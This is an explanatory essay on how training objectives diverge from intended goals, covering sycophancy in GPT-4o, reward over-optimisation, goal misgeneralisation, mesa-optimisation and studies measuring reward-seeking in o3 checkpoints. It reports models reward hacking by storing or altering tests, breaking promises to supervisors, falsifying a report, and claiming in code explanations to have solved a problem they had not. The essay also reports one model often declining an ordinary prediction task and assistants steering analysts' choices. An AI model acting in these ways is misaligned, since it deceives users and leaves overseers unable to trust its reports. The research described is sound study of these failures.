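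The trial with users was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in both training and the trial. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the ratings and kept everything else the same, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

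### Remedies

One remedy is to stop optimising before the true reward falls. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, a developer who stopped at d = 5 would get the full benefit, but finding that point requires an independent measure of the true reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early and did not produce a better answer for a given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends limiting optimisation but notes that this does not fix an unreliable reward.

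Averaging the scores of several reward models can reduce the errors themselves. Suppose four models each have an error variance equal to the variance of the true value. If their errors are independent, averaging cuts the expected share of error in a winning score from a half to a fifth. If half of each model's error variance comes from a mistake they all share, the share of error falls only to 38%, and adding more such models could never bring it below a third. Reward models trained on the same people's choices probably share many mistakes. Two papers cited in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) are consistent with this. One reports that ensembles of reward models help, and the other that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Developers can also lower the scores of answers about which a reward model is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues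 list both approaches among the methods that reduce over-optimisation.

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as a program's tests. This removes the preference for flattery and apologies, because neither affects the result of the check. The check can still be incomplete. A program may pass every test by storing the expected outputs, and a stronger search is more likely to find such a program. There is also no comparable check for whether advice to someone in distress is good, and sycophancy may do the most harm in that kind of conversation.

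Fresh human judgements address a different weakness. As training changes a chatbot, its answers become less like those that people originally compared, so developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds

b × d × ln k

to the final reward under reinforcement learning. With a = 1, b = 0.1 and d = 5, four rounds instead of one would raise it from 4.2 to 4.9. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it leaves regressional error untouched. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends testing the finished system on human judgements kept out of training, along with prompts designed to expose its faults.

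But the thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT were fresh human judgements too. New comparisons can correct a reward model that wrongly predicts people's choices, but they cannot help when people choose badly or can't see what they are judging. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. More feedback from people fooled by the same view would have rewarded the same behaviour.

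## Does a trained model pursue the objective it was trained on?

The robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball earned high ratings from the people judging it. It is tempting to say that the hand was trying to fool them, but it may just have learned a movement that they happened to rate highly. Calling approval its "objective" could mean any of three things:

- Training selected the model by its ratings, keeping the changes that raised them.
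- The finished model's behaviour gets high ratings.
- The model represents ratings internally and picks its movements in order to get them.

All training selects for behaviour that scores well. Anyone can check whether a model's behaviour does score well, though only in the situations they test. It is much harder to establish whether the model aims at high ratings, and this matters most when the situation changes. If a judge rating a robot hand moved to view it from the side, a hand that aimed at approval would look for a pose that worked from there, while one that had only learned a movement would repeat it.

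### Optimised and optimising

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. Its example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would do so, though the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This depends on how the system works internally, so its behaviour alone can't show whether it is an optimiser.

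Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through possible settings of a model. Most of the models it finds are more like the bottle cap, but it could also find a neural network that works by comparing plans, because that is a good way to do the task. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". Training selects models using the base objective, which programmers specify and which forum participants struggled to identify for GPT-3. A mesa-optimiser selects its own outputs using its mesa-objective, which is whatever objective training happened to find that worked.

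Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things will both score perfectly. In a new maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the first goes to the doors and the second to the furniture. Training is over by then, so the reward no longer influences either agent, and each acts on what it has already learned.

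Hubinger and colleagues call the difference between the programmers' intention and the base objective the outer alignment problem, and target mismatch, as in the health-cost algorithm, is an example. The inner alignment problem is the difference between the base objective and the mesa-objective. This difference can exist even if the programmers chose the perfect reward. They compare training to evolution, as the essay on next-token prediction does, and point out that people often decide not to have children, but they don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

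### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated something close to the maze example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

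*CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin 59.13% of the time. A program that only ran and jumped to the right got it 55.50% of the time, so most of the trained agent's successes may have been accidents. The agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

"Reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, so the reward gives no basis for learning one rather than the other, however many levels there are. Which one the agent learns depends on other factors, such as which is easier for its network to pick up. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and nothing in its training determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose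 the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

Levels where the two goals conflict can separate them. Suppose that 2% of training levels have a randomly placed coin, and that an agent which ignores coins still hits half of these by accident. Its average reward is 10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 9.9, compared with 10 for an agent that always gets the coin. That is a difference of only 1%, yet Langosco and colleagues found that randomising 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The reward stayed the same in both cases, and only the training levels changed. (It doesn't always take so little. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese appeared over quite a large area.)

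"Go right" is only a guess about what the agent learned, since it might have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the agent had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward, and the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin from the same reward.

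Langosco and colleagues say that an agent has learned the wrong goal if it earns little reward in a new setting but some goal explains its path better than a fixed, aimless routine does. They tested this definition on small grids. They calculated a probability of over 99% that the agent was goal-directed when it took a path to the goal's old position, but only 7% when it got stuck after the starting point moved. The test still measures behaviour, and the researchers say that their work does not show mesa-optimisation. An agent could move to the right from something like habit, without comparing plans. The experiment does show that a model can get excellent scores in training without aiming at what earned them.

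### Is reward what a model aims at?

Many people expected that a sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement learning would aim at reward itself, and might take control of whatever produced it. In 2022 Alex Turner, who had written his doctorate on reinforcement learning, argued that this misunderstands what reward does. His argument concerned methods that adjust a model directly according to the reward for its actions. In the simplest of these, the average update is proportional to

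R(x) × slope of ln q(x)

where q(x) is the probability that the model gave to action x, and the slope is the direction in which to shift the numbers inside the model to make x more likely. Reward appears only as a multiplier. It determines how strongly training reinforces whatever led to the action, and the model need not receive it as an input or represent it at all.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot earns the reward by recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin, so training strengthens those abilities. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does and considers pressing it. Its training has never reinforced choosing actions in order to get the button pressed. If it has come to care about tidying up rubbish, it also has a reason not to press the button, because the reward would train it to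 press the button instead of tidying up.

Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce models that aim at it, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the only red object in a maze. He also cited evolution as a case where selecting for something did not produce organisms that aim at it. Mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the reward-maximising behaviour don't show that real systems will aim at reward, he argued, because the proofs assume that the system keeps trying every action, and a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

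By 2025 language models were often reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way their designers did not intend, such as by storing a test's expected answers. People asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. One is meeting the stated specification in an unintended way, as with the stored answers. The other is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that calculates it. His essay had been about the second kind, and nearly all the observed cases were of the first.

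He stands by two of the essay's claims, that reward is not by definition what a trained system aims at, and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. The third claim is that systems trained this way won't primarily aim at the reward signal, which he treats as a prediction that the evidence so far supports. In one experiment, Anthropic encouraged a model to cheat in more and more serious ways, and it still changed its own reward function in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials.

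But Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that an untrained system has no concept of reward, so training would shape its other motives first. Before reinforcement learning begins, however, language models have already been trained on text about reward, including claims that clever AIs pursue it. If such a model starts an answer by reasoning about what will earn reward, training can reinforce that reasoning like any other. The concession is serious because the systems people now worry about most are language models.

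Turner's argument also applies less to systems that plan. One critic gave the example of two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly reverses the habit. If a network receives a record of its past rewards, the same training method can teach it to track where the reward is, although the method itself does no planning. When the reward moves, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets nothing and switches to the other without further training.

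This shows that training by reward can produce a system that follows reward, at least when reward is among its inputs, but not that planners in general aim at reward. MuZero, for instance, compares possible moves using its own estimates of future reward, which can be wrong in the same way as the CoinRun critic's.

### How training selects between motives

Turner and his critics agree that training strengthens whatever leads to reward. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based their 2025 behavioural selection model on this idea. It predicts that a pattern of thought will gain influence during training if it tends to come with behaviour that earns high reward.

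A hypothetical coding agent gets a reward of 1 when its program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. It might aim to give users what they asked for, to pass the tests, or to achieve some later goal, which it can pursue only if it scores well now and stays in use. If the tests are perfect, all three aims lead to the same programs and the same reward, so selection does not favour any of them.

Suppose that 5% of the tests are faulty and reject correct programs. At first, 99% of attempts are aimed at fulfilling the user's request and 1% at passing the tests. The first kind earns an average reward of 0.95 and the second earns 1. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the odds that an attempt is aimed at passing the tests grow by a factor of 1/0.95 per round. After 100 rounds, the odds have grown about 170-fold, and 63% of attempts are aimed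 at passing the tests.

The agent might instead learn a narrow trick for the faulty tests while otherwise doing what users ask. If it learned the trick after 20 rounds, both kinds of attempt would earn 1 from then on, and the share aimed at the tests would stay at about 3%. A later mathematical version of the model compares these two routes. A trick works for one kind of task, but thinking about the grader (the program or model that gives the reward) may help with many. In its simulations, more varied training tasks made reward-seeking more likely to win, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage and carried over well from one task to another. Nobody has yet measured whether these assumptions hold in the training of a large language model.

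### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If an agent that serves its users writes the same programs as one that serves its grader, we can tell them apart only where users and graders want different things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) created such conflicts by changing what models believed. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

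The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained one copy of a model on this set and another copy on a set with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what graders and users like, because a model that read about other models obeying a grader might simply imitate them. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The measure of reward-seeking is

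share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

If the shares were 70% and 40%, for example, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour.

Telling the model the grader's preference in a prompt would have been easier, but the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The opposing preference matters because, in early trials without one, models that learned what one party wanted often inferred that others wanted the same. A model could therefore follow the grader's preference to please its users.

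To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

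They then tested four checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

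Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

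The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the 87% does not itself show that the documents made it dishonest. The 9% is more informative because it shows that the late checkpoint usually kept its promise and gave up the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said that its developers wanted the task finished. Its honesty seems to have depended largely on what it believed would earn reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave similar results.

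The gap was also larger in models that had learned to reward hack. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to alter the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the gpt-oss-120b version had apparently learned something broader than how to alter them.

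This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model's choices depend on its beliefs about reward. But the trend comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways, and differences between the documents could make one party seem more persuasive than another. That would bias the size of a gap but would not easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, since the researchers had to adjust the method repeatedly before it worked reliably.

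Other evidence comes from models' internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that signs of grader awareness appeared inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This result comes closer to showing that a model uses a representation of its grader than any record of behaviour could.

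None of this quite refutes Turner. By his definition, a reward optimiser reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, and his prediction also requires it to interfere with the reward signal. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary of their study, an o3 checkpoint did something like choosing reward over the task. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose such examples for clarity, so the examples do not show how common this behaviour is. The study also does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues it for some other purpose.

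### The same reward with a different lesson

Models that learn to hack rewards can also start to misbehave in unrelated situations. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that telling a model during training that reward hacking was acceptable changed what else it learned from hacking. Højmark and colleagues explain that this can partly prevent the wider misbehaviour by reducing the conflict between what the developers seem to intend and what the grader rewards. A hack earns the same reward whether or not the model is told it is acceptable, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned. However, Anthropic notes in its account of a separate study that longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and that it may be hard to tell beforehand which wording will work.

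### Working back from checkpoints to the reward

Developers may not know what their reward encourages, especially when it comes from a reward model. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to infer what a reward encourages from how a model changes during training. Their method, Obj-Disco, approximates the reward by a weighted combination of objectives that people can read, such as "increase response length".

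Obj-Disco starts with an empty list of objectives and adds them one at a time. At each step it finds the prompts where the current list explains the reward worst, and gives another language model examples of how the answers to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. That model generates possible descriptions of the change. Obj-Disco picks the description that most improves the fit, then checks that other models can use it to score answers consistently and that the scores follow a steady trend over training.

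To test the result, Chen and colleagues trained new models on the recovered objectives and scored them with the original reward. The new models consistently earned over 90% of what the originally trained model earned. That percentage does not subtract the model's score before training, so it is weaker evidence if the model already scored well then. In a more direct test, people saw an answer from the originally trained model and picked the most similar of four others. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the model with no such training.

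Obj-Disco was more useful for finding undesirable objectives that nobody expected. Chen and colleagues applied it to a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one trial, the recovered objectives included more specific advice, longer answers and, with a small weight, greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts. Obj-Disco found at least one undesirable objective in 58.8% of 34 trials. Checking against 15 objectives that people had written in advance found one in 44.1% of trials, and asking a language model for a complete list in one go never found any. A developer should therefore run Obj-Disco several times, and cannot take a clean result as proof that nothing is wrong. The method also relies on language models as judges, which have their own biases.

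Obj-Disco describes what the reward favours and how behaviour changed in response, but it would not reveal what a model aims at. On CoinRun's training levels, such a method could report "reaches the coin more often" or "gets further right", and both would fit the reward equally well.

### Which systems have an aim?

A risk score like the hospital's was trained to predict cost and does so well, but it does not aim at accurate predictions, because it only calculates a number from a patient's record and compares no alternatives. A social media feed does search, looking for the posts with the highest predicted engagement. Engineers wrote that search and chose its score, so nobody has to infer what the feed optimises for from its behaviour.

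The difficult cases are systems that learn to choose actions. The CoinRun agents scored well only when the coin was where it had been in training, and if they had an aim, it was not the coin. Language models start reinforcement learning with concepts of reward and graders, which the CoinRun agents lacked. The o3 results suggest that such a model can come to aim partly at reward, and that this tendency varies with the task and can grow during training. These results come from checkpoints without safety training, so we can't infer from them how strong the tendency is in released models.

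## Who chooses the target, and how can the choice be checked?

Someone decides what a model should learn to predict. An organisation usually starts with a practical goal, such as protecting children from harm, and its staff have to turn that goal into a column of data that the model can learn to predict. Researchers call this problem formulation.

For a 2019 paper on problem formulation, Samir Passi and Solon Barocas observed data scientists at work. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes that paper's main lesson as that people choose targets through judgement and negotiation. Drawing on this and similar research, *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) reports that teams often discover only when they build a prototype that their records cannot support the target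 they wanted. They then collect more data or switch to a target with better records, so the final target depends on which records exist as well as on the goal.

Building a prototype used to be slow, so most teams could try only one or a few targets. Software can now train a model for each candidate target in seconds, and language models can write the code for the whole analysis. This makes targets easier to compare but also changes how people choose them.

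### Choosing a target by its score

Guo and colleagues divide the problem into two functions: g builds a target from recorded outcomes, and f predicts that target from the inputs. Researchers can test f against the labels, but they can't test g this way because the outcome that matters isn't in the data. A person has to judge whether the target is relevant to the goal, while a computer can immediately display how well a model predicts it.

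To find out how this affects people's choices, the researchers recruited 48 science and technology students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. The data came from a survey about how the COVID-19 pandemic had affected students. In one task, participants chose a target for a model that would identify students whose mental health had suffered, and in the other, students whose academic performance had suffered. A target could be any of ten yes-or-no survey answers or two of them joined with "or", such as "worried about mental health or angry while attending classes". This gave 55 possible targets per task. For each one, the software trained a model and showed its sensitivity, the share of target cases that the model found. The researchers had picked the ten answers so that there was a trade-off between relevance and sensitivity.

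Each participant used two of the four versions of the software. One version gave no recommendations. Another ranked the targets by sensitivity, and a third ranked them by relevance, which a language model estimated by comparing the wording of each target with that of the goal. The fourth used both measures and gave the top rank to the targets that no other target beat on both.

Participants who saw no relevance scores chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant by 1.1 to 1.3 standard deviations, a large difference. Even without recommendations, people typically began with relevant targets and moved towards ones with higher sensitivity. Guo and colleagues call this performance bias. Participants seemed unaware of it, since they described their final choice as "moderately relevant" and were equally confident in it whichever version they had used.

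The researchers found the same pattern when they calculated relevance from participants' own comparisons of the targets, instead of using scores from the language model that produced the rankings. This makes it less likely that people who followed the model's advice did well only because the same model supplied the relevance scores. It is less clear how far the result applies outside the experiment. The participants were students, the researchers deliberately set relevance against sensitivity, and sensitivity is easy to raise, since a model can reach 100% by flagging everyone. Experts might also pay less attention to a score and more to what the target means.

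Choosing a more predictable target is sometimes right. Doctors would like a warning of sepsis twelve hours before it begins, but there may be too few signs that early for a model to be reliable. A model that predicts it three or six hours ahead may help more patients. Doctors who choose the later warning know how much time they are giving up, unlike the people in the experiment, who didn't notice that they were giving up relevance.

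### Letting a language model choose

An analyst who asks a language model to build a predictive model may also let it choose the target. Zhang and Coston tested how well language models choose targets when past decisions have affected the recorded outcomes, as intensive care did for pneumonia patients with asthma. They picked this problem partly because readers can check the code for a concrete remedy, which is to train only on people who did not receive the intervention.

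The researchers used three settings:

- Child welfare: hotline workers decide which reports about children to investigate. The label is whether somebody reports the child again within six months, and the intended target is the risk of this if nobody investigates.
- Healthcare: a health system decides whom to enrol in a programme of extra care. The label is the cost of the patient's care, and the intended target is the expected cost without the programme.
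- Employment: an agency decides whom to enrol in job training. The label is later earnings, and the intended target is expected earnings without the training.

The child-welfare records were synthetic. On average, 30% of the children would be reported again without an investigation and 10% with one, and about half the cases were investigated. If workers had picked those cases at random, a model trained on all the records would predict an average risk of about 20%, but hotline staff need to know the risk without an investigation, which averages 30%.

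Each request described the task, explained the columns, showed ten example rows and asked for Python code. The seven versions of the prompt differed only in how much guidance they added. Zhang and Coston sent each version 30 times in each setting to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested six of the models in August 2026 and the five newer ones in late September. The table shows how often the code used a suitable method for estimating the outcome without intervention. Each cell gives the figure for the August models, then for the newer ones.

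| Guidance added to the prompt | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 23% | 0%, 2% | 20%, 78% |
| How decisions may affect outcomes, and when people will use the predictions | 51%, 100% | 57%, 99% | 51%, 99% |
| The same, plus a brief mention of the target | 56%, 99% | 67%, 99% | 79%, 100% |
| The same, plus a fuller definition of the target | 68%, 100% | 72%, 99% | 78%, 100% |
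| The target in mathematical notation, and the assumption needed to estimate it | 93%, 100% | 96%, 100% | 99%, 100% |
| Which records to train on, and why | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Target, assumption and records together | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% |

The newer models needed only a plain description of the setting, but that description included the hint that outcomes might differ between investigated and uninvestigated cases because investigation may protect children. Analysts who don't already know about this problem can't supply that hint. They will probably send something closer to the prompt with no guidance, and with that prompt even the newer models usually failed in two of the three settings.

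The results without guidance also varied between datasets and models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 both used a suitable method in all 30 employment responses, but in only 7 and 24 of their child-welfare responses, respectively. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because the data come from a well-known study that researchers often use to discuss the effects of interventions. They had altered the data to make them harder to recognise, but some responses still named a dataset's source or related research.

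The healthcare figure of 2% may matter less than the 23% for child welfare, even though it is the lowest. Fewer than 1% of the patients had enrolled in the programme, so including them in training would change most predictions very little, though it might have a larger effect on predictions for the sickest patients, who are the most likely to enrol. Even the successful healthcare responses predicted cost, which the health-cost algorithm had already shown to be a poor stand-in for need. The study did not test whether language models would detect this problem.

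### Explanations that don't match the code

Many responses explained the problem correctly but did not address it in the code. Without guidance, the newer models did this in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. In 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, the response included a warning that its code did not estimate the outcome without intervention. Somebody who ran the code without reading the warning would get the wrong predictions.

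False claims to have solved the problem are more dangerous. One response used both investigated and uninvestigated cases for training, but described the result as a ranking by risk "if a case were not screened in", meaning if nobody investigated. On the three prompts that described the setting in plain language, 8.1% of the August models' responses included a misleading claim of this kind, compared with 0.15% of the newer models' responses.

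Even suitable code gives the right answer only if assumptions such as unconfoundedness and overlap hold. When the prompt specified which records to use, nearly all the models complied, but only 2% of suitable responses from the August models and 21% from the newer ones named any such assumption. In 44 other child-welfare responses, 43 of them from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model declined to predict risk for individual children, citing ethical reasons.

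Claude Opus 4.8 graded the responses. An author checked its judgements of the code in 105 of the newer responses in the main sample and agreed in 104, so grading errors probably don't explain the results. A bigger limitation is that each test consisted of one request and one reply. In practice, an analyst might question the first answer and get a better one.

### Do analysts notice?

An experiment by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic suggests that analysts often accept a language model's choice of outcome. Fifty analysts experienced in estimating the effects of interventions used Claude Code, a programming assistant, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme. They had to make four choices, each between two reasonable options. According to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал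 ИИ-агент*, one choice was whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or per unit of cost.

For each choice, the researchers secretly picked an option at random and instructed the assistant to argue for it. The assistant could not misrepresent the data and had to back down if the evidence went against it. Zhang and Coston report that analysts chose the assistant's option 86% of the time overall and 92% of the time for the outcome measure. If the assistant had no influence, they would have chosen its option about 50% of the time.

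According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had already stated a preference changed it 60% of the time when the assistant disagreed, and 6% of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% used at least one of the assistant's arguments to justify their choices, but only 15% credited the assistant. About half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the assistant's.

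The analysts were not necessarily careless, since both options were defensible and it can be sensible to accept a good argument. The researchers also made the assistants' preferences stronger than they might be in ordinary use. The assistants may have helped with other parts of the task. Three of the 50 analysts with an assistant made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 without one, although those 11 had chosen to work alone and were less experienced on average. The assistants' preferences had a weaker effect on the final advice. When the assistant favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard in the researchers' main analysis.

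Choosing an outcome measure is partly a decision about what the client wants. A cooperative that is short of land should probably care about yield per hectare, and one that is short of money about yield per unit of cost. In the experiment, a random draw chose the measure for nearly all the analysts, and most of them could give reasons for the one they got. Outside an experiment, the assistant's preference might come from its training or its instructions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) assigned different beliefs to AI agents and let them try many analyses of the same data. The agents tended to select final analyses that fitted their assigned beliefs.

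### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as depression or intelligence. They call these constructs, and a measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the intended construct. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this idea to algorithms in their 2021 paper *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that every measure of a construct rests on assumptions, and that writing these down makes it easier to find a mismatch between the measure and the construct. For the health-cost algorithm, one assumption was that equally sick patients cost about the same.

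Construct validity has several parts. A measure has content validity if it covers every important aspect of the construct, and convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. It has discriminant validity if it does not measure something else. A questionnaire about depression, for instance, may actually measure anxiety, which often occurs with depression but can need different treatment.

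Algorithms can fail in the same way. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* describes how St George's, a British medical school, used an algorithm that screened out women and racial minorities, as it had learned to do from past admissions decisions. It could have looked accurate when measured against those same decisions. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect benefit fraud, but used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy, which included honest mistakes.

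The paper proposes a statistical test. The evaluator lists one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the intended target, and one impermissible outcome, which the algorithm should not be predicting. The impermissible outcome can be a personal characteristic such as race, or simply the wrong quantity. The evaluator recalibrates the algorithm's scores for each outcome separately and calculates the average loss. The algorithm has discriminant validity in this sense if

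loss on the impermissible outcome > loss on every permissible outcome

Suppose a college's algorithm gives half the applicants a high score and half a low one. The table below uses invented figures to show how often each of three outcomes occurs in each half, and the cross-entropy when the evaluator uses those rates as predictions.

| Outcome | High scores | Low scores | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
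| Good grades later (permissible) | 70% | 40% | 0.64 |
| Applicant is a woman (impermissible) | 55% | 45% | 0.69 |
| Applicant went to a private school (impermissible) | 80% | 30% | 0.56 |

The score predicts private schooling best, then grades, then gender. This suggests that the algorithm may mostly be identifying privately educated applicants, who also get better grades. An admissions officer who saw only that high scorers got better grades might be satisfied with the score.

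With real data, a difference in loss could be due to chance, so an algorithm passes the test only when the evidence for discriminant validity is strong enough. An algorithm that lacks discriminant validity should therefore rarely pass. But one that has it may fail, for example because there are too few cases, so a failure is inconclusive. In the paper's admissions example, the test established discriminant validity for gender but not for race. The evidence was not strong enough to rule out that the algorithm predicts race at least as well as it predicts the permissible outcomes, but this does not prove that the algorithm selects by race.

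*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* recommends reconsidering the target, the data and whether to make the prediction at all when an algorithm fails the test. This is more drastic than the common response to an unfair result, which is to retrain the model with a penalty for unfairness. An algorithm that passes may still have faults, because the test covers only the alternatives someone thought to name. For example, if family income influences both grades and later employment, an algorithm that mainly detects family income could pass a test that used grades and employment as permissible outcomes and gender as the impermissible one.

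### A sequence of checks

These findings suggest an order for checking a target. In the child-welfare hotline example, the agency should first write down the intended target without looking at what its database contains. Zhang and Coston describe this target as a child's risk of harm if the hotline screens the case out. Their description includes the decision the prediction assumes, which is easy to leave out.

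The agency can then write down the recorded quantity that will stand in for the target, here a second report within six months among children whose cases nobody investigated. Comparing this with the description of the target shows what the agency is assuming, and people who know the field can dispute those assumptions. For instance, a second report requires somebody to notice and call, so children whom teachers and social workers see often may seem to be at higher risk than children in equal danger whom few people see.

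It is best to decide which targets are relevant before anyone knows how well a model predicts them, given what happened to the students in Guo and colleagues' experiment. The agency can then train a model on each plausible label and compare the cases they select. If two models each select 100 children and agree on 70, the choice of label determines who gets the other 30 places. The files of the 60 children selected by only one model are worth reading. Close agreement is less informative, because the labels may share a fault.

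The next check uses outcomes that the model never trained on. For the hotline, these might be hospital records of injuries, or a detailed review of a few hundred cases by experienced staff. Such outcomes are most useful if they come from a different process than the training data. A third report to the same hotline would depend on the same callers as the second, so it would repeat many of the same errors. In the health-cost study, blood tests were valuable because they did not depend on how much anyone had spent on treatment. The agency can also use these outcomes in the test of discriminant validity. The impermissible outcome could be, for example, the number of past contacts with social services. The published test needs a yes-or-no version of this, such as whether there were more than three.

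Finally, somebody should read the code and confirm which column it uses as the label, which rows it trains on, how it weights them and how it produces a prediction. This is needed even when a language model has explained the code clearly, because some of the explanations in the study were wrong. Zhang and Coston recommend most of these steps, but they have not tested whether their guidelines help analysts. Following these steps won't settle whether a hotline should score families at all, which depends on what happens to the families it flags and how much power the agency has over them.

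### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter requirements for data than for objectives. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Under Article 10, the data used to train and test such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of its intended purpose. Developers must also examine the data for likely biases and state their assumptions about what the data measure.

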